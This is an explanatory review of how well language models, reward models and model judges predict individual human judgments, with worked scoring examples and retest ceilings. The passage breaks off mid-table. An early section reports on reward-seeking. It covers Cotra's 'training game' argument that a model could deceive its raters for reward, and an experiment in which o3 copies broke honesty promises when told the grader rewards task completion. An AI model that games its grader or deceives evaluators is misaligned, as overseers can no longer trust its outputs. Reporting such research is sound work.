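# How accurately language models predict individual human judgments and preferences

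## What does it mean to predict one person's judgment, and how is it scored?

Researchers and companies now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to forecast what people will prefer, believe and choose. They may predict which of two answers to the same request a person, called a rater, will pick as better. They may also predict a survey answer, such as how strongly someone agrees that vaccines are safe, or a choice in an experiment, such as how much money to share with a stranger or whether to buy a product at a randomly selected price. Each such question, rating task or choice is called an item.

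There are three usual ways to have a model do these tasks. The simplest is to put a description of the person, called a persona, in the prompt and ask for the answer that person would give. A persona can be a few demographic facts or a very long text. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of roughly two-hour interviews that an AI voice interviewer held with 1,052 US adults. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to 500 questions from each of 2,058 people for the same purpose. A model that is given one real person's data and asked to answer as that person is called a digital twin.

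Fine-tuning continues a model's training on human answers, which changes its internal weights and not just its prompt. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. A reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers and then gives any new answer a score. It predicts that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability.

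Interest in predicting individual judgments is partly financial. Surveys of health attitudes are expensive and slow, as Huang and Lee (2026) note in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, and Toubia and colleagues suggest that simulated participants could help researchers choose which experiments to run with real ones. One startup in this business recently raised $100 million, according to Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Accuracy also matters for reward models, which stand in for human raters when developers train chatbots on human feedback, because a reward model's mistakes about what people like can end up in the chatbot.

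Predicting individual judgments also matters for safety, because a system that can predict its evaluators' judgments can aim at their approval. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) argued that a capable model trained on human feedback would come to understand the psychology of the people judging it. Since people make systematic errors, such a model could sometimes earn more reward by deceiving them than by doing what they wanted. Cotra called this playing "the training game". Her talk *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky* gives an example in which the model infers that crowdworkers are comparing its answers and works out which one they will like.

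Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* why reward-seeking is hard to catch. When the grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues the developers' intentions. To tell the two apart, they took copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and gave them invented documents about what the grader rewards. A late copy broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier copy did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The experiment measured how readily the models followed a preference that the documents spelled out, so it doesn't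 show how accurately they could predict one unaided.

### Three targets

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from mixing up different meanings of "accurate". *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits each answer into the item mean, which is the average human answer to that item, and the person's deviation, which is how far their answer lies above or below that mean.

A set of predictions can be right or wrong in three ways. It gets the item mean right if the average prediction for each item matches the average human answer. It gets the spread right if the predictions for an item also vary as much as the human answers do, and in the same pattern. It gets an individual's answer right only if that person's predicted deviation from the item mean matches their actual deviation.

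Suppose three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, answer two items on a scale from 0 to 100. They answer 70, 80 and 90 on item A, and 10, 20 and 30 on item B. A model predicts all six answers perfectly, but then the predictions are shuffled, so that Ana's go to Ben, Ben's go to Chloe and Chloe's go to Ana. The predictions still match the first target, the average, which is 80 on item A and 20 on item B. They also match the second, the spread, because the numbers are the same. But they miss the third, each person's own answer, for all three people. Ana gave the lowest answer on both items and now has the highest prediction on both.

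Which target matters depends on the use. A pollster who wants the national average needs only the item mean. Someone studying polarization also needs the spread. A digital twin meant to replace a particular customer or voter has to predict that person's judgments. In training on human feedback, an ordinary reward model gives each answer the same score whoever the rater is, so at best it can predict what the majority of raters will pick. For a model rated by a pool of anonymous people, predicting their average taste would likewise help most, and predicting individual deviations would help only if the model could tell who was judging.

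Success on one target is weak evidence of success on the others. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on an unpublished 2010 experiment about buying Korean instant noodles under 12 promotions. Several models came reasonably close to the average number of packs people bought. The researchers also measured the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the predicted answers would have to move to match the human ones. The best model's distance was 1.467, worse than the 0.641 of a baseline that ignored the promotions and always predicted the pooled human distribution. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that twins can reproduce average experimental effects while carrying little information about which individuals differ from the average.

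### The scores

Exact-match accuracy is the plainest measure, and the natural one for a choice between two answers or a multiple-choice question:

exact-match accuracy = 100 × (predictions identical to the person's answer) ÷ (all predictions)

Whether a score is good depends on the items being predicted. On the 150 questions that Park and colleagues took from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, random guessing scores 35%. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everybody scores 59.3%, and it uses no information about any individual. For a pair of chatbot answers where seven in ten raters prefer the same one, predicting that answer for every rater scores 70%.

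Exact match is harsh on numerical scales, where a near miss deserves some credit. Normalized accuracy gives it. If an item's scale runs from a to b, an answer x becomes

z = 100 × (x − a) ÷ (b − a)

and the prediction goes through the same conversion to become ẑ. Then

normalized accuracy = 100 − average of |ẑ − z|

On a 1-to-7 scale, a prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 is off by one of six possible steps and scores 83.3. For a yes/no item, the formula reduces to exact match, so Toubia and colleagues can apply one definition to their whole dataset. The measure is generous, since uniformly random answers scored 62.9 in the 19 new studies that Peng and colleagues ran with people from the Twin-2K-500 sample.

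A correlation asks instead whether high predictions go with high answers:

r = Σ(ẑ − average ẑ)(z − average z) ÷ √[Σ(ẑ − average ẑ)² × Σ(z − average z)²]

The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and its value depends on which answers are compared. A pooled correlation combines all people and all items. A per-item correlation is calculated across the people who answered one item, then averaged across items. The difference is large because some items draw higher answers than others, and a model can raise its pooled correlation by predicting which items those are. The same is true of a correlation across questions within one person. Peng and colleagues, who use the per-item version, give this as one reason their figures are so much lower than those in Park and colleagues' original study.

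De-meaned R² keeps all the data together but removes the item means first. With m for the human mean of the item,

de-meaned R² = [correlation between (z − m) and (ẑ − m), over all people and items]²

A value of 0 means that the predicted deviations have no linear relationship to the real ones, and 1 means that the relationship is perfectly linear. A model can score 1 even if its predicted deviations are all too large or too small. Because squaring removes the sign, a model that ranks everyone exactly backwards can also score 1.

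If a model predicts 80 on item A and 20 on item B for Ana, Ben and Chloe alike, its errors on each item are 10, 0 and 10. The average error is 6.7, so its normalized accuracy is 93.3. Its pooled correlation is √(5400 ÷ 5800), or about 0.96. Both scores are excellent, even though the model doesn't distinguish between the three people. The table compares this model with one that gets everybody's order right but predicts 10 points too high, and with the shuffled predictions.

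| Predictor | Normalized accuracy | Pooled correlation | Per-item correlation | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 for everyone | 93.3 | 0.96 | none (count as 0) | none (count as 0) |
| Each person's answer plus 10 | 90.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perfect answers, shuffled | 86.7 | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.25, from a negative correlation |

The "none" entries mark cases where the predictions never vary, which leaves the correlation undefined; Peng and colleagues enter a 0 in such cases. The −0.50 is specific to this shuffle, and the per-item correlation averages zero over all six ways of assigning the three sets of answers to three people.

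The model in the middle row puts people in exactly the right order, yet normalized accuracy ranks it below the model that has no information about individuals. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. On a question about feeling a lack of control, twins built from demographics alone correlated 0.105 with their human counterparts, while twins built from each person's full survey record correlated 0.555. Normalized accuracy rose only from 89.2 to 90.7.

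Huang and Lee found the same split with 340 survey respondents and three models. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic that discounts chance agreement and penalizes big misses more than small ones. On whether vaccines are safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest agreement of the three models but also the largest average error, almost one point on a five-point scale. It predicted that 34% of people would disagree, but only 4% did. On a second question, about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, rewriting the prompt as a formal survey record raised the same model's agreement but made its overall distribution of answers less accurate.

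De-meaned R² subtracts the human mean from the predictions, so a model that is off by different amounts on different items scores lower even when it orders people perfectly. If its predictions for everyone are 10 points too high on item A and 10 too low on item B, the score drops to 0.40. Subtracting the model's own item means instead brings the score back to 1. Ahn and colleagues use the human mean for their main results and report the version with the model's means as a check.

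Accuracy scores can be misleadingly high, so they need to be compared with a baseline. An item-mean baseline predicts that each person will give the average answer of the other participants, and uses no information about that person. Including the person in the average would leak their own answer into the prediction. Ahn and colleagues divide participants into five groups and predict each group from the other four. In the three-person example, leaving each person out would change the predictions for item A to 85 for Ana, 80 for Ben and 75 for Chloe, and lower the baseline's accuracy to 90. With thousands of participants, the adjustment is tiny. If a twin cannot beat this baseline, its accuracy is not evidence that it captures anything specific to the person. Even a perfect twin would score below 100, because people do not always repeat their own answers.

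Psychologists who study how well people judge each other's personalities already make these distinctions. They separate normative accuracy, seeing how someone resembles the average person, from distinctive accuracy, seeing how that person differs from the average. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* explains that they do this because most people resemble the average, so a judge can seem perceptive about a stranger just by knowing what people are generally like. *Accuracy in Judging Others’ Personalities* distinguishes trait accuracy, which compares people on one trait, from profile accuracy, which compares traits within one person, and this parallels the choice between correlations. Ahn and colleagues adopted this field's practice of subtracting the item mean.

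### What published studies have checked

Work on language models has mostly tested the easier targets. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers, posted or published since January 2023, that propose, use or test language models as substitutes for human respondents. After setting aside 16 critiques and 9 papers without experiments, they recorded the most demanding check in each of the 52 empirical papers that applied surrogate predictions. That check was the item mean or another group-level comparison in 35 papers and the spread in 11. Only 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. All six averaged an error or agreement score over those answers, and a flat prediction of 80 and 20 does well on that kind of score. None of the six reported an item-mean baseline.

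Under the strict rule behind this count, a paper did not qualify as testing individuals if it matched one answer per person or pooled such matches. Ahn and colleagues say this is narrower than ordinary usage. They also added some papers by hand, so the 77 are not a complete count of the field's papers. Some of the most direct tests of individual prediction, including the one by Peng and colleagues, are among the 16 critiques, so they are not counted in the 52. Practice may also be changing. Park and colleagues' original study is one of the six, and its revised version reports the 59.3% that comes from giving everyone the most common answer.

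## How consistent are people with themselves, and what limit does that set?

Suppose Ana rates her trust in newspapers at 70 out of 100 in March and 60 in April, though her life and views haven't changed. A model couldn't predict which of the two numbers she would give, however detailed its description of her. Predicting 65 is a sensible compromise, but it would be off by 5 points both times.

An answer z therefore has three parts:

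z = m + s + e

Here m is the item mean and s is the stable signal, the part of Ana's deviation from the mean that recurs when she answers the item again. The rest, e, is noise, such as a slip of the mouse, a passing mood, or a word she read differently the second time. Noise may have causes, but it counts as noise because someone who knows Ana, but not the particular afternoon, can't predict it. A prediction made beforehand can match e only by luck, so over many answers its average squared error can't fall below the variance of e.

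Asking people the same question twice measures the noise in their answers only roughly. If they remember their first answers and repeat them, the noise looks smaller than it is. If they change their minds, the change counts as noise, even though a well-informed predictor might have predicted both answers.

### How often people repeat their answers

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the interview study, had its participants retake the surveys and games after two weeks. On the 150 General Social Survey questions kept in the revised version, people gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. (The first version reported 81.25% on 177 questions, but the team later dropped 27 of them because the interview had asked almost the same thing.) Two weeks is a short gap, and the consistency was higher than reliability estimates from the survey's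 own panels, whose rounds are two years apart, on 108 of the 131 questions that had both figures.

Consistency also depends on the task. Over two weeks, participants' scores on the five main personality traits moved by 0.30 points on a 1-to-5 scale, while predicting the sample average for everyone was off by 0.65. Each trait score averages eight to ten questions, which cancels out much of the noise. Choices in five economic games, such as how much money to give a stranger, moved by 0.21 on a 0-to-1 scale, while predicting the sample average was off by 0.28. So a person's earlier choice in a game predicted their later one only modestly better than the sample average did.

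Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked people the same 88 questions twice, as reported in *Database Report*, the journal article on Twin-2K-500. The questions came from 17 tasks, most of them classic experiments on biases in judgment. People's second answers scored 81.7% against their first (81.6% when Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the calculation). This score isn't comparable with the similar survey figure, because these tasks use a closeness score on which random guessing gets 59.2%.

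People seem less consistent when they choose between AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Ten people came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first called one answer "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" judgments.

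With so little data, sampling error alone means the true overall figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. The difference between strong and slight preferences is plausible but could be due to chance.

### Ratings in feedback datasets

Most datasets of human feedback never show a rater the same item twice. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for near-repeats instead, as part of an argument that many of the ratings used to train chatbots don't reflect genuine preferences. They used two datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request to a chatbot is. They used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more.

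By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median inconsistency rate across individual raters was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. A pooled rate of 20% and a median of 56% can both be right if a minority of consistent raters supplied most of the pairs, or if the median leaves out raters who had no inconsistent pair. But Ghafouri and colleagues also report an average difference of 23.7 points across all the PRISM pairs. If four-fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the remaining fifth would have to differ by an average of more than 58 points. That seems too high, since the exact repeats among them differed by an average of 35. It is safer to conclude that large swings are common in PRISM than to rely on either percentage.

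PluriHarms tested consistency with only seven pairs of requests. In four of them, one request was more harmful than the other, so a difference of 15 points could be correct. The other three pairs are a fairer test because the two requests mean the same thing in different words. On these, 29.2% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to one wording of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

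Some PRISM raters scored the same exchange more than once. The team examined 44 such cases, in which the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One person scored a greeting and the chatbot's bland reply at 10, 50 and 100. The team selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so they show how large the differences can get but not how often they occur. The team classed 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", where the content gives nobody a reason to prefer anything, and 14 as preferences that the rater constructed on the spot from whichever consideration came to mind.

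Raters' inconsistency may not cancel out when their scores are averaged. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests 13.2 points more harmful than the other half, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could come from the scale, though, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

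### From retest agreement to a ceiling

It is tempting to treat 68% as the limit for a model that predicts choices between AI answers. But the first choice was partly noise too, and a model doesn't have to copy it. Suppose that each time a person sees a pair, they pick the first answer with probability p, independently of what they picked before. They repeat themselves when they pick the first answer twice or the second answer twice:

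retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The best predictor knows p and always names the likelier answer:

ceiling = max(p, 1 − p)

If a person picks the first of two answers with probability p = 0.8 each time they are asked, they agree with their earlier choice 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. The best predictor always guesses the first answer and is right 80% of the time. A model that imitated the person perfectly, by picking the first answer at random 80% of the time, would be right only 68% of the time, so the most faithful simulation of a person is not the most accurate predictor.

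The same 68% agreement could also come about if 36% of the choices were completely fixed and the other 64% were coin flips, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. The best predictor would also score 68%, because it would get every fixed choice and half of the coin flips right.

These two cases are the extremes. The ceiling can't be lower than the agreement, because p² + (1 − p)² is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, and an average can't exceed the larger of the two. For a given agreement a, the ceiling is highest when every choice is equally uncertain, and it then equals

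(1 + √(2a − 1)) ÷ 2

| Repeated choices between AI answers | Retest agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First called "slightly better" | 58.6% | 58.6% | 70.7% |
| All | 68.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| First called "much better" | 73.9% | 73.9% | 84.6% |

The ranges are approximate because participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a failure to repeat. Adding participants would make the agreement figure more precise but would not narrow the range between the two ceilings. A third round of questions would not narrow it either, because the chance of three identical choices depends on the same quantity, p(1 − p), as the chance of two. Researchers would need at least four answers to each item to begin telling the cases apart.

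With more than two options, the agreement is the sum of the options' squared probabilities. The square of the largest probability is one term in that sum, so the ceiling can't exceed √a. For the survey questions, the ceiling is between 79.5% and 89.2%. A model that scored 83% would, without contradiction, predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do.

Correlations work in a similar way. If the noise is equally large on both occasions and unrelated between them, then

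retest correlation = variance of s ÷ (variance of s + variance of e)

Ahn and colleagues correlated the two answers that Twin-2K-500 participants gave to each of 49 items, typically about four weeks apart, after subtracting the item means. The correlation was 0.612, so 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations from those means is stable signal and 38.8% is noise. A predictor that knew the stable signal exactly would correlate √0.612 = 0.78 with a new answer, so the ceiling on de-meaned R² is 61.2%. An earlier answer correlates only 0.612 with the new one because it is noisy too, so its R² is 0.612², or about 37%. Averaging two earlier answers would raise this to 46%, and averaging five to 54%.

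Nearly all of the noise comes from people changing their answers to particular questions, which accounts for 37.5 of the 38.8 percentage points. The other 1.3 points come from people answering everything higher or lower the second time. The 61.2% ceiling is specific to these 49 items, 21 of which come from experiments on biased reasoning.

### One rater or a whole panel

All of this assumes that the model has information about the person whose answer it is predicting. In work on chatbot preferences, the target is often the answer of an unknown rater or the majority vote of a panel. If seven in ten raters firmly prefer answer A and the rest firmly prefer B, a model with enough information about each rater could be right every time. Without information about who is rating, a model can be right at most 70% of the time. If the target is the majority vote, always predicting A is right 84% of the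 time for panels of five and 98% for panels of 25, because individual differences average out.

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate such ceilings for graphic design. Two panels of five professional designers compared pairs of posters, logos and similar work from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony. The panel was unanimous on 17.3% of the 4,320 comparisons, split 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

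Their first ceiling is 0.741, and they describe it as the accuracy of a single designer measured against the majority of the other four, a "leave-one-out" score. But the formula divides the size of the majority by five:

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741

This counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority. Without that vote, a 3–2 split becomes a 2–2 tie for each of the three designers on the winning side, and a 3–1 majority against each of the two on the losing side. If a tie counts as half, the score on these pairs falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the overall figure falls to about 0.60.

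The 0.741 figure measures how often a predictor would be right about a randomly chosen member of the panel if it already knew how the panel had voted. It is too high for designers outside the panel, because small panels produce majorities by chance; five people voting by coin flip would reach 0.69 on average. The vote splits imply that two designers on the same panel agree on about 58% of pairs. If p now stands for the share of designers who prefer the first image, the earlier formulas put the limit for an unknown designer between 58% and 70%.

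The second ceiling, 0.767, is for predicting the majority. It assumes a model that gets every unanimous and 4–1 pair right and guesses on the 3–2 pairs, which gives 0.173 + 0.361 + 0.233. This is more a convention than a hard limit, because a good model could predict some 3–2 votes that reflect a real lean among designers, and some 4–1 votes are due to chance.

How accurate a model looks depends on the ceiling it is compared with. Nine existing image scorers and model judges agreed with the majority between 49.9% and 54.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. A small network that Zhu and colleagues trained on the TASTE ratings reached 61.1%, which is far below 74.1% but about level with a single designer on the corrected count. The designers ranked each set of images only once, so these data can't show how much of their disagreement comes from differences in taste and how much from each designer's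 inconsistency.

### Accuracy as a share of retest accuracy

Many studies report a model's accuracy as a fraction of people's consistency with themselves. The first version of the interview study reported that its simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants' own retest. The simulations got 68.85% of the answers right, the participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time, and 68.85 ÷ 81.25 is 0.85. Park and colleagues call this ratio "normalized accuracy", but it is different from the closeness score of the same name. Toubia and colleagues report a similar ratio of about 88% for their twins, from an accuracy of 71.7% and a retest accuracy of 81.7%.

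Such ratios are less impressive than they sound, because a model can achieve much of the accuracy they measure without any information about the person. On the 150 survey questions, random guessing is 44% as accurate as the retest, and giving everyone the most common answer is 75% as accurate. On the Twin-2K-500 tasks, random guessing reaches 72% of retest accuracy. Ahn and colleagues recalculated the ratio for the twins and got 89.0%, lower than the 92.6% for a baseline that predicts each item's mean.

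A more informative number is how far the model gets from a simple baseline toward the retest:

share of the gap closed = (model − baseline) ÷ (retest − baseline)

In the revised analysis, the GPT-4o simulations built from interviews score 65.6% on the 150 questions, which is 0.83 of people's retest agreement of 79.5%. Always predicting the most common answer scores 59.3%, so the simulations close 31% of the gap between that baseline and retest agreement, or (65.6 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3). The 0.83 ratio may be too high, because retest agreement is not the upper limit on accuracy. If the best possible predictor would score 89.2%, the simulations reach 0.74 of what is achievable.

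Averaging over people can inflate the figure further. Park and colleagues divide each simulation's accuracy by the participant's own consistency, then average these ratios. If a participant repeated only 60% of their answers and the simulation got 66% right, the ratio is 1.1. On the personality test, simulations that combine interviews and surveys have an average correlation of 0.86 with people's trait scores, compared with 0.95 for the retest, yet the average ratio is 1.00. The revised version of the study no longer leads with the ratio and reports raw accuracy next to the retest figure.

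## How well do reward models and model judges predict which answer raters prefer?

Most reward models have no information about the person choosing between two answers. Neither do most model judges, which are general language models asked which answer is better. Both usually predict between 60% and 75% of real human votes correctly.

### How a reward model learns

Training starts with a request x, two answers to it, and a record of which answer a person chose. Developers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer, which picks the next word, with one that outputs a single number, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *WorldPM*. The model processes the request with each answer separately and outputs two scores, r(x, A) and r(x, B). The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between them into the probability that a rater prefers A:

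P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer the person actually chose:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred)

Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg. A reward model gives answer A, a short list of steps, a score of 1.2 and answer B, a long essay, a score of 0.4. The gap of 0.8 means the model assigns a probability of 0.69 to the rater choosing A. If the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap slightly. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.17, and training narrows the gap. The adjustment is about 2.2 times as strong in the second case, because it is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the chosen answer (0.69 instead of 0.31). Adding 10 to both scores would not change the probability or the loss, because both depend only on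 the gap.

If many raters judge this pair and seven in ten choose A, the average loss is lowest when the formula gives A a probability of 0.7. This requires a score gap of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. A well-trained reward model therefore estimates the share of raters who will prefer each answer.

Often each pair has only one vote, as in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people send a request to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. The model then has to estimate that share from similar pairs. The site's rankings use the same formula, with one score for each chatbot.

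When each competitor has a single score, the odds must multiply. If A beats B two to one and B beats C two to one, A must beat C four to one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that this rule gives the wrong odds for closely related chatbots in the Arena. Reward models may not have the same problem, because they score individual answers rather than chatbots. It is still a hypothesis that they partly share it.

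### How a model judge differs

A model judge needs no training on votes. Its prompt contains the request, both answers and an instruction to say which is better, sometimes with a list of criteria. The order of the answers can affect the verdict. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 21 judges in *JudgeProfile*, including on single qualities such as clarity. The two smallest, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, chose the second answer about 80% of the time.

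The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) scores both passes against the human vote and averages the scores, so a judge that always picks the first answer gets exactly 50%. Another method averages the judge's stated confidence in each answer over the two orders and picks the answer with the higher average.

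Correcting for answer order helps only a little. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tested several corrections on about 53,800 Arena comparisons, using the open model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. Without correction, the judge matched about 63% of the votes. Simpler corrections raised this to about 65%, and one fitted to human votes, which adjusts the judge's confidence based on features of the two answers, raised it to 68%.

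### Correct answers and popular answers

Some of the best-known scores for reward models and judges don't measure how well they predict which answers people prefer. One example is RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,865 cases cover factuality, focus, math, precise instruction following, safety and ties (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). Outside the ties group, each case has one "chosen" answer and three rejected ones. In much of the benchmark, the chosen answer is better for a reason anyone could check, such as a correct result, so a model can find it by solving the problem, without any information about people's tastes.

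When Cao and colleagues tested their 21 judges on pairs of answers from RewardBench 2, the average score was 84.6%. On three sets of Arena votes, the averages were between 59.6% and 63.8%. Two of the judges show how far the tests can come apart:

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (largely correctness) | 66.9% | 93.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 81.4% | 94.4% |
| Arena votes, general requests | 62.5% | 64.0% |
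| Arena votes, expert requests | 63.0% | 59.0% |
| Arena votes in the PPE benchmark | 66.9% | 69.7% |

Kimi K3 is far better at finding correct answers, but the two judges are about equally good at predicting votes. Each set of votes has 449 to 1,000 test pairs, so the differences in the last three rows could be due to chance.

RewardBench 2 scores are somewhat related to how well judges predict people's preferences. Very weak judges do badly on everything, and among the 18 judges that scored above 80% on RewardBench 2, scoring ten points higher went with scoring about 2.6 points higher on the general Arena votes. A rise from 84% to 94% on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge will predict people's preferences much better.

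Reward models can also differ widely in benchmark score yet predict votes equally well. Wang and colleagues compared a model trained on votes from the question site Quora with ArmoRM, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. ArmoRM scored 89.8% on the original RewardBench and the Quora model scored 69.0%, but each matched 60.2% of a set of Arena votes.

Tests of correctness can still help in choosing a reward model for training a chatbot. Malik and colleagues found that reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 were highly correlated with their results in later use. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, found that among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the quality of the chatbots trained with those models.

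### Accuracy on human votes

The smaller reward models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2025 predicted the Arena votes in PPE only modestly better than a coin flip. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model each time on 800,000 pairs of forum posts, treating the post with more net upvotes as preferred. Accuracy on the Arena votes ranged from 55.1% after training on Reddit to 62.9% after training on the mathematics section of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Training on the mathematics section worked as well as training on all of Stack Exchange, which gave 62.8%, so much of what these models learned must apply across subjects.

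Training on votes from the Arena itself seems to help considerably. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model that the company behind the Arena had developed. It has 32 billion parameters and learned from more than five million human choices. They compared it with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model, on the same held-out votes:

| Type of request | Arena's own reward model | Public reward model |
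|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Math | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The company's model was better on every type of request, but it is also four times as large. The comparison can't separate the effects of model size, the amount of training data, and training on votes from the same website. The math result is based on only 120 pairs, so the true figure could be from about 80% to 92%. Votes on math may be easier to predict because users tend to vote for the correct answer, though the study didn't test this.

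Li and colleagues excluded every pair without a clear human winner and used a language model to select the requests that best fitted each category. Their results therefore cover only decisive votes on Arena requests that are clear examples of each category.

Differences of this size can change which chatbot looks best. When Li and colleagues ranked 18 chatbots on everyday requests with each of the two reward models, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.25.

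General models acting as judges do about as well as a good reward model that hasn't had Arena-scale training. Of the 21 judges in *JudgeProfile*, Gemma-4-31B scored highest on Arena votes, with 65.4% for general requests and 66.4% for expert ones. Kimi K3 scored highest on the PPE votes, with 69.7%.

Chi and colleagues studied 6,858 votes, each between two websites that AI models had built from the same request. Gemini 3 Flash matched 65.6% of the votes when it received only the websites' code. Adding a screenshot raised this to 67.6%, and adding a recording of an AI agent clicking through each site raised it to 69.1%. The recordings did not improve the accuracy of a second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna. They did raise the accuracy of a reward model with 9 billion parameters, trained on 20,160 earlier votes, from 68.2% to about 70%.

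The researchers chose both judges partly for their low cost, so more expensive models might do better. Still, Gemini gained only 3.5 points from the recordings, even though they were much closer to what the voters had seen.

Results for longer pieces of work are similar. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) built *DSArena*, a site where users upload a dataset and a question, and two unnamed models each produce a full analysis with a report. It collected 2,038 votes from 779 users over four months. When three models judged 500 of the comparisons, Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched 67.2% of the human votes, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna 66.2%.

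### How often two people agree

Whether 67% is good depends on how often a second person would have picked the same answer. That rate is unknown for most of these datasets because each comparison has only one vote. The closest estimates come from smaller studies in which several people judged the same pair.

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that strong model judges matched human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). *MindTailor* (2026) reports that pairs of human raters in that study agreed about 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included.

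Newer judges do not always reach that level on the same data. The best of the 21 judges in *JudgeProfile* matched 73.6% of the non-tied votes from the 2023 study's benchmark, MT-Bench. After Cao and colleagues fitted a simple formula to three-quarters of the votes, several judges matched about 81% of the remaining quarter. But MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the two sets of votes probably share some questions.

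A model judge can also seem to beat people when it is scored against the majority and they are scored against each other, because a majority is easier to predict than a single person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 participants compared pairs of written arguments. Two participants agreed with each other 56.0% of the time, while a model judge agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time.

A fairer comparison is with how often one person agrees with the majority of the others. If two people agree 56% of the time, the formulas for repeated choices imply that one person agrees with the majority of a large panel between 56% and 67% of the time. The judge's lead could therefore be as small as 5 points. The lead does seem to be real, because in a test that left out one participant at a time, the judge matched the remaining participants at least as well as the omitted participant did in 84.1% of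 cases.

In other tasks, model judges don't outperform people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined judges on three software benchmarks, including summaries of code and descriptions of code changes. The judges often seemed to match or surpass people when scored against pooled human labels. But people did better overall on all three benchmarks once the researchers gave the human raters a matching baseline and controlled for how the contested items were selected.

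The table compares the best results with the available human figures. All of them exclude ties except the one for arguments. The sources are Cao and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Chi and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and *STATe-of-Thoughts*.

| What people compared | Best model result | Agreement between two people |
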